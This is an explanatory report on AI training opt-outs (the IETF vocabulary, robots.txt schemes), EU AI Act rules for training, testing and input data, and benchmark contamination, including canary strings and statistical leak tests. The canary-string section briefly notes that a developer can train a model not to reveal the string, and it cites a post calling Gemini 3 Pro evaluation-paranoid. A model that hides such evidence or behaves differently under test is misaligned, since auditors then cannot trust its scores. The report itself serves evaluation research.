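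By the time the group met in Zürich in late 2025, the inference category had been removed, and participants disputed nearly all the remaining categories. Keller works at Open Future, so its *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* is an insider's account. The group generally assumed that most content owners wanted to allow search and that many wanted to refuse other uses at inference time. A publisher would want to set these two preferences separately, but search engines have long fed web pages to AI models to produce their results. If a refusal of all model input were read literally, it could remove a newspaper from the ordinary list of links. Some AI developers also objected that a category based on input would cover internal processing that users never see.

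Participants from AI developers that also run search engines proposed classifying uses by what appears on the screen, so that a list of links with short excerpts would be one use and a generated summary another. Some publishers had similar ideas. In *Vocabulary For Expressing AI Substitutive Usage*, Silver (2025) of Advance, the group that owns Condé Nast, proposed a category for inference-time uses likely to produce substitutes for the original.

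Classifying uses by output helps publishers because they can test it by asking the chatbot a question, and because it matches the harm they allege in court. But it gives them no say over a page that shapes an answer without visibly appearing in it. The group also could not agree on whether output delivered to another program, such as an AI agent, should count. If it doesn't, an agent could read the taxi story for a user without that use falling under the category.

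The Zürich participants first drew up an "AI output" category with search as a special case, limited to links and verbatim excerpts. Then a search company's representative confirmed that ordinary search needs models trained on the pages in its index, so a publisher that refused training but allowed search would have sent contradictory instructions. The group then let each output category include the training it required and kept a separate category for training foundation models. Participants also disagreed about the word "search", which people use to mean very different things, and used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

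The April 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) had only two categories, search and AI model training. AI model training meant using a page in "the production or refinement" of a model that can generate content. The draft gave publishers no way to state a preference about chatbot retrieval. The same month, Le Meur (2026) pointed out in *IETF AI-Pref Wiki* that the group's list of use cases referred to "use" and "input of a model" instead of retrieval. It also treated Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, as a question of presentation.

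In September the vocabulary again included a category for retrieval, called "AI use", which means giving a page to a generative model when the user did not directly provide it. The definition addresses several earlier objections. It excludes models that only classify, rank or score, so much of a search engine's machinery is unaffected. It also excludes text that users paste in themselves. The search category now requires a link to the original, allows excerpts only to help users judge relevance, and excludes summaries. An AI Overview built from the taxi story would therefore appear to be AI use, not search.

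The drafters have not decided whether a user who supplies only a link has "directly" provided the page. If a link is enough, a publisher's refusal would not apply when a reader asks an assistant to summarise a particular article, which is the case in which Perplexity looks most like a research assistant. digitalmedusa warns in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* that broad opt-outs may block the summaries, translations and assistants that people depend on.

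The group planned to submit both documents for approval in August 2026. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Alissa Cooper, 2026) reported in November that the group was close to agreeing on training and had provisionally agreed on most of the search definition, but that inference was still contentious.

### Evaluation

Neither these three drafts nor the Zürich proposals have a category for evaluation. The June 2025 wording covered it by accident, because an examiner who puts a passage from the taxi story above some comprehension questions is using the passage as input to a trained model. The April 2026 wording did not cover it. Under the September draft, coverage depends on who counts as the user. If the examiner does, the test is not AI use, because the user provided the passage directly. If only a customer of a finished product does, the test is AI use, and a newspaper that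 wrote `ai-use=n` to keep its reporting out of chatbots would also have refused comprehension tests, probably without meaning to.

The gap matters more to the owner of a test, who usually wants evaluators to run the questions, developers to keep them out of training data, and models not to look up the answers during the test. The label `train-ai=n` covers only training. Adding `ai-use=n` might forbid running the test, and adding `ai-use=y` would permit looking up the answers, so the labels cannot express all three wishes. A test author who posts the questions on GitHub also doesn't control GitHub's robots.txt, and Keller and Thomson treat a preference in that file as coming from the server.

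A label for evaluation use would be easy to write, but the group has spent its time on publishers and search companies, which have little reason to ask for one.

### Schemes already in use

While the IETF debates, publishers use other methods. The oldest is to block crawlers by name. This separates training from retrieval only where a company runs a different crawler for each, as OpenAI does with GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. Publishers also have to keep adding names as new crawlers appear.

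On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a shortcut. Existing software discards robots.txt lines that it does not recognise, which would include the new Content-Usage line. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, therefore puts the preference where a crawler's name would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

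This refuses AI training on the whole site except the press kit. It does not stop any crawler from fetching the pages, and a rule addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk does not count as a training preference. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, Google aims for early 2027, and the other two gave no date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and keeps its existing crawler controls. Meta has made no commitment.

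Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, though Alissa Cooper thinks adoption by four large companies may make it the practical standard. She also criticises its scope, arguing that the two supporters that hold almost the whole web search market could have offered an equally simple way to allow search while refusing training.

The same three lines also have different effects at different companies. A site that blocks Google-Extended, Google's existing control, refuses both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and on Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google will treat the shared training refusal as a block on Google-Extended unless the site mentions Google-Extended separately. So a newspaper that refuses only training will also disappear from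 grounded Gemini answers. AI Overviews and AI Mode, which are part of Google Search, have their own opt-out.

Microsoft will read the shared line as a refusal of training only, and it is adding a separate preference for grounding that a publisher sets page by page. One of the settings allows grounding in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but refuses it in the service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Some publishers now rely on NoArchive, an older tag that Microsoft had reinterpreted as an AI opt-out. Microsoft will stop honouring it for that purpose on 1 March 2027, and once a site uses either new preference on any page, Microsoft will ignore NoArchive on all the site's other pages.

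Two further schemes come from outside the AI companies. Cloudflare launched one of them, content signals, in September 2025 as a line in robots.txt such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no`. specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt* notes that AI providers have not yet announced support for any shared mechanism that separates all three uses. Cloudflare's labels are easy to confuse with the IETF's, and a publisher who copies its "yes" and "no" into a Content-Usage line states no preference.

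Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds terms and prices through a licence file that a publisher links from robots.txt. The file can set separate conditions, including payment, for training, AI input and search. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, RSL's backers are mainly US online publishers and companies that deliver web traffic, and they present themselves as a new kind of collective rights organisation. Their aim resembles that of music societies, which license many owners' works together.

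| Scheme | Training | Retrieval for AI answers | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's crawler names | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | OAI-SearchBot |
| Google-Extended | One switch with retrieval in Gemini | One switch with training | Not affected |
| Shared training line | Yes | No, except at Google | No |
| Cloudflare's content signals | `ai-train` | `ai-input` | `search` |
| RSL | Separate terms | Separate terms | Separate terms |

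None of them has a setting for evaluation.

### Do crawlers obey?

The evidence is limited. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports figures from ScalePost, a firm that tracked more than 50 publishers' sites. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt.

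Even crawlers that obey the file perfectly could produce this figure, because a crawler needs to read the file only once a day or so before it fetches thousands of pages. Also, 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 a day for each site. A better test would count each crawler's requests for pages that the file disallowed for it.

Even that test works only for rules about access. If GPTBot opens a page that the Times has closed to it, the Times can see the visit in its server logs. If a company fetches a page lawfully for search and then trains on it despite `train-ai=n`, the logs look the same as if it had obeyed. Keller and Thomson wanted categories that describe observable outcomes, but training and AI use happen on the developer's computers, where publishers can't observe them. A publisher that replaces a block with a preference can state its wishes more precisely,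 but it loses its main way of checking whether companies follow them.

Developers can also get pages without visiting the site. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, called the shared line "window dressing". He noted that the four companies had not promised to avoid buying from scrapers or using Common Crawl. He still thought it was worth having as one more control among many.

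### How a preference can become binding

The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication and auditing of AI training from the group's work, partly because the IETF writes specifications and has no power over those who ignore them. The April 2026 draft contained a statement that preferences "do not themselves create rights, obligations, or prohibitions", which a developer could have quoted in court against a publisher. The September draft omits that statement and leaves the legal effect of preferences to other rules.

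Several such rules exist, including the opt-out from text and data mining in the EU's copyright directive. Alissa Cooper notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise to follow machine-readable preferences. The vocabulary fits EU law less well than it did in 2025, because the mining exception covers any automated analysis, while `train-ai=n` now refuses only the training of generative models. A publisher can no longer use one label to reserve everything the directive allows.

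In the United States, a clear refusal would at least weaken an argument like OpenAI's that a publisher's silence amounted to permission. A publisher can go further by making its preference a contract term or by adding a technical barrier, which lets it invoke the law against circumvention, as Reddit did.

Regulators can also require a company to offer and respect an opt-out. In 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI search features, and gave it nine months to comply. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports that Google will offer the control worldwide, although the order covers only UK sites. Publishers are still unsure how much the control will protect them if more and more readers get answers without clicking a link.

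## The EU AI Act: separate rules for training, testing and input data

The IETF group has no label for evaluation, but EU law has defined testing data since 2024. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines training, validation, testing and input data separately and sets different duties for them. These duties concern what companies must check, record and publish about their data. The Act leaves copying to copyright law and most uses of personal data to data-protection law.

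### The definitions

The European Commission's official online text of *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which in a language model are the weights. Developers use validation data to evaluate a trained system and tune the settings that training does not adjust, such as how long training lasts. This helps them notice overfitting, where a system does well on examples it has seen but badly on new ones. They use testing data for "an independent evaluation" to confirm the system's expected performance before release. Input data is data given to the system or "directly acquired" by it, which it uses to produce an output. This definition fits retrieved data well.

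Each definition depends on how the data is used, so one file can meet several. An exam question is testing data when an evaluator uses it to measure a system, and it is also input data because the system answers it.

Developers may take validation data from the training set. Even when they keep it separate, it influences which model they choose. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score, that version may have scored best partly by luck, so its score is probably a little too high. Testing data is meant to give a score that nothing in development has influenced.

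### Data for high-risk systems

Article 10 sets quality rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and AI that works as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Suppose a hospital buys a system that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The company that built it is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer". The provider must apply the same rules to its training, validation and testing data. It must record where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected, and it must look for gaps and for biases that could harm patients. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place where the system will be used, so records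 from a large city hospital may be a poor test for a rural clinic.

A provider can also build a high-risk system without training a model, for example by having doctors write the rules by hand. Article 10 then covers only the testing data, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* shows in its comparison of the old and amended wording. Covering testing data makes sense in both cases, because a poor test can hide a fault in handwritten rules as easily as in a trained model.

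Article 26 makes deployers responsible for input data, which Article 10 does not cover, to the extent that they control it. A hospital that deploys a system, for example, must ensure that the data its staff enter are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The rule protects patients from bad decisions but does not protect the owners of documents that the system retrieves.

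None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The legislators separated these changes from a larger package and hurried them through, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses.

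### Does "independent" rule out contamination?

In the definition of testing data, "independent" is better read as describing the data than the evaluator. Under Article 10, providers are expected to prepare their own testing data, and Article 3 allows validation data to come from the training set but includes no similar allowance for testing data. On this reading, testing data that has leaked into training no longer provides an independent evaluation.

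But a definition does not impose a duty, and Article 10 has no explicit rule against leaks between training and testing data. A regulator could rely on its requirement that datasets have "appropriate statistical properties", since separation from the training data is one of the most basic properties of a fair test. A provider would have a poor defence if it replied that a leaked file is not testing data and so falls outside Article 10. Article 9 separately requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, and the provider would have admitted that it had no independent test.

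A technical standard may settle the point. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a draft standard with a section on the use of datasets, "especially semantic independence of testing data". James Davenport, of the University of Bath, convenes the European working group on data. The word "semantic" suggests that the group had more in mind than copied text. A translated test question, for example, has essentially the same meaning as the original, but OpenAI's word-matching filter for GPT-3 would have missed it.

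Once the EU publishes the reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. If the final text keeps the section on independence, checking for contamination will probably become the normal way to comply with Article 10. Article 10 will still apply only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover a developer that advertises a chatbot with an inflated MMLU score.

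### Sensitive data for finding bias

The Act gives developers more freedom to check a system for bias than to train it. For example, the provider of the hospital system might test it on 1,000 urgent cases, 900 from the ethnic majority and 100 from a minority. If the system misses 72 of the majority patients and 28 of the minority patients, its miss rate is 8% for the majority and 28% for the minority. A provider that cannot look at ethnicity would see only the overall rate of 10%.

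Data-protection law places much tighter limits on using "special category" data, such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, than on using other personal data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments replaced that permission, which was in Article 10, with a wider one in a new Article 4a.

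The new permission covers deployers as well as providers, and other AI systems and models as well as high-risk ones. The hospital could now run the ethnicity check itself, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could run one too. For this wider group, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not require this group to look for such bias. Companies can use the permission before December 2027, because the legislators wanted providers to be able to prepare for the high-risk rules.

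The company may use the records only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for correcting the bias. It must protect the records, limit their reuse, control and document access to them, and write down why it needed them. It may not pass them to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

These conditions suit measurement better than training. After a test, the company can delete the records and keep only the two error rates. If it corrects the bias by retraining on the same records, some of their effect stays in the weights after deletion. Article 4a allows "correction" but does not settle whether such weights are a problem. It is safer to use ethnicity only to find the gap, then close it with better training data that omits ethnicity.

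The ban on sharing also makes outside checks harder, because an auditor who is neither the provider nor the deployer cannot receive the records, even though outsiders are often more credible examiners. Davenport's group did not try to standardise the permission in its original form, partly because none of its members knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

The Act gives no similar permission to use patients' ethnicity just to make the system more accurate. A company that wants to do that needs a ground in data-protection law, such as explicit consent. The legislators justify the difference by a "substantial public interest" in protecting people from discrimination. This is a good reason to allow the check, because the people whose data the company uses belong to the groups that stand to benefit, though a particular patient might still prefer to refuse.

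### Testing before release

EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market. Other EU law still applies to these activities. A laboratory that runs an unreleased model on a copyrighted exam has no obligations under the AI Act for that test, but it must still comply with copyright law.

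The exemption is consistent with Article 10 if the duties apply to the finished product, although the two seem to conflict because testing data is by definition used for checks before release. A provider that sells its hospital system must be able to show that the data it used met the rules, while one that abandons the system in the laboratory has no such duty. In practice, a provider that plans to sell has to keep records from the start, because it can't reconstruct them afterwards.

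The exemption also does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". If the hospital tries an unfinished system on patients as they arrive, the provider needs a testing plan and normally the patients' informed consent. The 2026 amendments opened this kind of testing to high-risk products such as medical devices. They also let EU countries allow it for products that mostly fall under separate safety laws, such as machinery.

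This is the Act's clearest consent rule for evaluation, but it protects only people who take part in a live test. A former patient whose record is in a test dataset is not a participant and has to rely on data-protection law.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Article 53 has applied to the makers of these models since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date.

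Developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires it to describe the data for "training, testing and validation, where applicable", including its type, its origin and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the documentation also includes the model's evaluation results, and that regulators can see it on request. According to Mishcon de Reya, companies that build on the model receive a shorter description, which also covers testing data. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk".

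The documentation should help a regulator ask about contamination, but may not show whether it occurred. A company can truthfully describe its training data as web pages and its tests as public exams without knowing whether the exams were among the web pages.

Article 53 also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-out from text and data mining, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Makers of open-source models must publish the summary too.

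### What the public summary contains

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that developers must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and all kinds of content, whether or not anyone owns rights in it. A developer that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

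How much a developer must disclose about its training data depends on the source. For pages it scraped itself, the developer must name its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For data licensed from its owners, the developer only has to tick a box and name the kind of content, such as text or video. The Commission reasons that these owners already know about the use because they signed the contract.

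Public datasets have their own part of the form. A developer that used Common Crawl, as OpenAI did, reports it there by name and does not have to list the domains inside it. The New York Times might therefore not find its domain in a summary even if thousands of its articles were in the training data, and would have to search Common Crawl for them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer owners who ask about domains missing from the list.

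The summary is of little use for finding leaked test questions. A developer must name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that kind used in training. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. A benchmark of 15,000 questions with 100 tokens each has 1.5 million tokens, which is 200,000 times too small. If a crawler picked up the questions from GitHub, the summary might list github.com, but the benchmark's author would learn almost nothing from that.

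### When retrieved data comes back in

The template does not require developers to list data that a model uses only while answering, for example through retrieval. The Commission's reason is that Article 53 mentions only "training". The Commission makes an exception where "the model actively learns from this input data", but does not define "actively learns".

The more sensible reading follows the Act's definition of training, so that a model learns from a page only if the page changes its weights. Researchers often say that a model also learns "in context" when it adapts to examples in its prompt, but if that counted, nearly every retrieved page would belong in the summary and the exclusion would exclude almost nothing.

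On that reading, a company does not have to add a news article to the summary if its chatbot only fetches the article, answers from it and discards it. The same applies if an assistant saves notes from the article in a separate memory file, although a user may think it has learned something. If the company later trains on a conversation that still contains the article's text, the article becomes training content. The company must then update the summary at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is materially significant. The form also includes a question on whether the company trains the model continuously on new data.

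| Duty | Training data | Validation and testing data | Input data | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10: quality of data for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26: relevance of input to high-risk systems | No | No | Yes, where the deployer controls it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Annex XI: technical documentation of general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | No | 2 August 2025 |
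| Public summary for general-purpose models | Yes | No | Only if the model learns from it | 2 August 2025 |

### The Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it a way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Unlike a harmonised standard, it creates no presumption of conformity.

The copyright chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers web crawling for text and data mining and for training. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls or other effective technical barriers, to skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers, and to obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission has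 consulted on which opt-out protocols should qualify.

A crawler that fetches a page only to answer a question appears to fall outside these promises. The promise about outputs has a similar gap, because signatories promise only to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing "training content". A chatbot that copies out a news story it has just retrieved is not reproducing training content unless the story was also in its training data. The code therefore does little to restrict the retrieval copying at issue in the Perplexity and Google cases, though copyright law still applies to it.

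Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) objected to a similar limit in the third draft, noting that the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law in general, while the draft's commitments mostly dealt with data scraped from the web. The final chapter still deals mostly with scraped data, and for pages that somebody else scraped, it only restates that copyright law applies.

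The safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must make their risk evaluations internally valid, meaning free of methodological flaws that could undermine the results. The chapter's examples of how to show this include keeping test data out of training and "respecting canary strings". This is the most explicit treatment of contamination in the EU's rules, but it is only an example of good practice, and it covers tests of serious risks, not the scores that companies advertise.

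The chapter has a firmer rule for outside evaluators' test runs. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This would close one route Zhang and colleagues identified, in which private test questions reach a developer when someone runs them on its servers.

Contamination can also distort the code's exemptions. A company may skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. Suppose the earlier model can solve 60% of a test without leaked answers but scores 68% because some answers were in its training data. A new model that scores 65% without leaked answers meets the condition, although it is more capable. The company would still have to meet the other conditions, including that it foresees no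 materially different risk.

### One case report in three uses

Suppose a medical journal puts a case report online about a woman whose doctors mistook a torn aorta for indigestion.

If a developer crawls the report to train a general-purpose model, the developer's copyright policy must respect any opt-out by the journal. The technical documentation must describe the type and origin of the training data, but need not describe each article. The public summary will list the journal's domain only if the developer took enough text from it.

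The company that makes the hospital system then tests it by entering the woman's first symptoms from the report and checking whether the system marks her as urgent. Article 10 will require the company to consider whether its test cases resemble the hospital's patients. Journals tend to publish rare cases, so a test made only of such reports would probably not meet this requirement. The Act does not give the journal any control over this use.

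If the company built its system on the developer's model, that model may have been trained on the test cases and their outcomes, in which case the test would not be independent. The company cannot rule this out from the information the Act gives it, which is a general description of the training data and a public summary that omits individual works. The Act therefore requires the company to test properly, even though it may be unable to find out whether this happened. The company could write new cases or ask the developer to search the training data, but Article 53 does not require the developer to agree.

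Finally, a man describes his chest pain to a chatbot, which retrieves the report and uses it to answer him. The report is now input data, so the chatbot's maker need not mention it in the public summary unless the maker later trains on the conversation. If the hospital's system retrieved the report instead, Article 10 would not cover the retrieved copy. An outdated report could mislead that system as badly as an error in its training data, but the provider would have to address this under its general duties on risk and accuracy.

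### Should the summary cover retrieval?

The Commission's choice follows the wording of the Act, and a template can't add a duty that the legislators left out. Practical reasons also support it. The maker of a model often doesn't know what the model retrieves, because another company runs the search engine or database. Retrieved pages also change constantly, so a summary updated twice a year would soon be out of date. And a publisher can often see retrieval for itself, in the links under an answer or in its server logs.

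Publishers can fairly reply that a chatbot may read ten pages and link to three, and that their server logs do not show when a company buys a page from a scraper or takes it from someone else's index. The newspapers allege this kind of sourcing in the Perplexity and Brave suits. The Commission accepts in a footnote that retrieved data may significantly influence a model's answers and may matter to people who want to enforce their rights, but it leaves disclosure of such data voluntary.

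The omission looks worse beside Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in the Google case. He thinks the EU's special right for news publishers covers retrieval but not training. If the Court agrees, the summary will give publishers information about training but none about retrieval, the use that this right covers.

The practical objections are strongest for a company that only supplies a model to others. They are much weaker for one that runs its own crawler, index and chatbot, because it could list the domains it retrieves from most often in the same format as its training domains. A sensible rule would require whoever operates the retrieval service to publish this list, but legislators would have to add that requirement to the Act.

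## The BIG-bench canary string: keeping test questions out of training

The "canary strings" in the EU's code of practice originated with BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark). A large group of researchers published it on GitHub in 2022, with more than 200 tasks, from simple arithmetic to tests for social bias. Blair recalls in *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* that people worried at the time about developers training models on web pages that included the tests.

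Every BIG-bench task file therefore contains the same unique string, and people who discussed the benchmark were meant to include it too. Unlike a preference in robots.txt, the string is part of the file, so copying the whole file to another site copies the string too.

### How the string works

A marked task file might look like this (the code is invented):

```
{
  "canary": "TEST DATA. DO NOT TRAIN. 9c1e47d2-60b8-4f3a-a5d7-18e2c0b96f34",
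  "question": "What is 48 + 76?",
  "answer": "124"
}
```

Before training, a developer searches its dataset for the canary string and drops any document that contains it. This takes little computation because the software looks for one fixed string instead of comparing each document with thousands of questions. Many later benchmarks include BIG-bench's string, so filtering for it also removes tests the developer has never heard of.

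After training, outsiders can use the same string to check whether the filter worked. They ask the model for the BIG-bench canary string, with web search off so that the model cannot look it up, and compare the reply with the original. The code has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, too many to guess, so a model that gets every digit right had the string in its training data.

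### What a reproduced string proves

According to Blair, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced the string. In an earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair reports that Gemini 3 Pro reproduces it reliably and infers that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data.

A model's ability to reproduce the string is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that it trained on BIG-bench questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, notes that the string also appears in posts about it, such as Blair's. A developer could train on a hundred of those posts without including any test questions. A model is also more likely to memorise the string than any other part of BIG-bench, because models retain repeated text much better than text that occurs once. Each question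 may appear in only one file, while the string appears in every file, in other benchmarks and in blog posts.

Recalling the tasks themselves is much stronger evidence of contamination than recalling the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test of GPT-4's base model on 19 BIG-bench tasks, in which the model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four, including the arithmetic task. The model could not have reconstructed that code from a discussion of the string, so the files, or copies of them, were in the training data. The test does not show how much this raised GPT-4's scores.

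A model that fails to produce the string may still have trained on the questions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, anyone can strip the string out of a test and keep the rest. A developer can also train a model not to reveal it.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the hardest case to explain, because Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the report it published with the release, that it drops documents containing the string. Blair calls the model's ability to reproduce the string mysterious and does not guess at the cause. Anthropic acknowledges that unusual formatting lets some test documents get past its filters. That could have happened to documents containing the string, although the system card does not discuss the model's ability to reproduce it.

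### Filtering by matched questions

According to Dave Orr, who has worked on the problem at Google, the company searches its training data for the text of test questions and removes documents that contain them, instead of filtering on the string. Blair thinks this is weaker than filtering on the string and could miss benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude, blog posts in which a model works through test problems, and a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds.

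Orr replied that Google's method should catch the blog posts and the ornithologists whether or not anyone had added the string, which is why Google uses it. He would use both methods if the choice were his. He is right about the ornithologists, because people chatting about birds have no reason to paste in a hexadecimal code. But Google's filter would catch them only if they quoted the question fairly closely. Blair's point about unknown benchmarks still holds, because a developer cannot search for questions it does not have.

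| Document in the training data | Filter on the string | Filter on matched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Marked file from a benchmark the developer knows | Removes it | Removes it |
| Marked file from a benchmark the developer has never heard of | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Copy of a known test without the string | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Rephrased or translated question without the string | Keeps it | Usually keeps it |
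| Post that quotes the string but no questions | Removes it | Keeps it |

Filtering on the string removes something harmless only in the last row, and a developer loses very little by dropping a few posts about benchmarks. Mowshowitz would filter for both and exclude any document with the string, in case it contains something relevant to a test. A possible objection is that anybody could then use the string as an opt-out. If the Times pasted it into the taxi story, a developer that filtered on it would drop the article. That may be awkward for a developer that wants the article, but it is hardly a reason to object to test authors using the string.

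For Opus 4.5, Anthropic combined the string with two kinds of matching. It removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, which works well for multiple-choice exams such as MMLU. For longer tests, it removed a document if more than 40% of its 20-token runs overlapped with a test. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks that Anthropic reports, and found little contamination for many of them.

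Some material still got through. One question from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability in lowest terms. Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 favourable cases out of 32,768, which reduces to 109/128, but then wrongly subtracted one case and got 27,903/32,768. Those two numbers add up to 60,671, yet the model answered 237, the correct sum (109 + 128). Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and its investigation found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models in the training data.

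This reply would count as a success in the score, and only someone who read the working and knew some arithmetic would see that the answer did not follow from it.

Most filters miss rephrased test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searches the training data of AI2's Olmo models for "semantic duplicates", passages that pose the same problem as a test item in other words. Every training dataset contained duplicates of items from MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Angulo and colleagues reproduced published filtering methods, which removed few of the duplicates. They also cite an experiment in which training a fairly small model on rephrased test items raised its scores to GPT-4's level.

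In the same research, semantic duplicates were rare in the training data, yet most test items had at least one, so a low contamination rate can mislead. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives contamination as a share of training documents. The highest rate in any dataset, based on matching runs of eight words or tokens, was 0.026%. At the next highest rate, 0.017%, a dataset of a billion documents would contain 170,000 matching documents, more than ten times the number of questions in MMLU. A rate per document does not show what share of the test leaked, which is what affects a score.

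The K2-Horizon developers checked their data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. This protects their published scores, but not the results of anyone who later tests the models on the other 190.

Some developers release data without filtering out test questions and leave that job to whoever uses it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a public training dataset of more than a trillion tokens, translated into 36 languages. The released version was not filtered for test questions, although the English source documents were filtered for the paper's own experiments. A developer that trains on the Finnish translation could search it for MMLU questions in English and find none, even if it contained them in Finnish. A canary string would probably survive translation, since a hexadecimal code contains nothing to translate.

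### Testing a model by the order of the questions

Outsiders who can't see the training data need another way to detect a leak, preferably one that works for old benchmarks without a canary string. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) detects leaks from the order of a benchmark's questions. Because that order is often arbitrary, a model has no basis for predicting that question 2 follows question 1 unless it has memorised the file, as ERNIE had with MMLU's algebra questions.

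The auditor joins all the questions into one long text in the published order and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word. The auditor then shuffles the questions, repeats the calculation and does this *m* times. If *k* of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the test gives

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the auditor tries 99 shuffles and two of them are more probable than the published order, then *p* = (2 + 1)/100 = 0.03. For a clean model, the published order is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 orders, so it ranks in the top three only 3% of the time. If 40 shuffles were more probable, *p* would be 0.41 and the auditor would have no evidence of a leak. The added 1 counts the published order itself, so *p* can never be zero.

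With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible *p* is 1/100, however thoroughly the model has memorised the test. An auditor who checks hundreds of combinations of model and benchmark needs a much smaller *p*, because some models that never trained on the test will reach 0.01 by luck. Reaching one in fifty billion would take about fifty billion shuffles.

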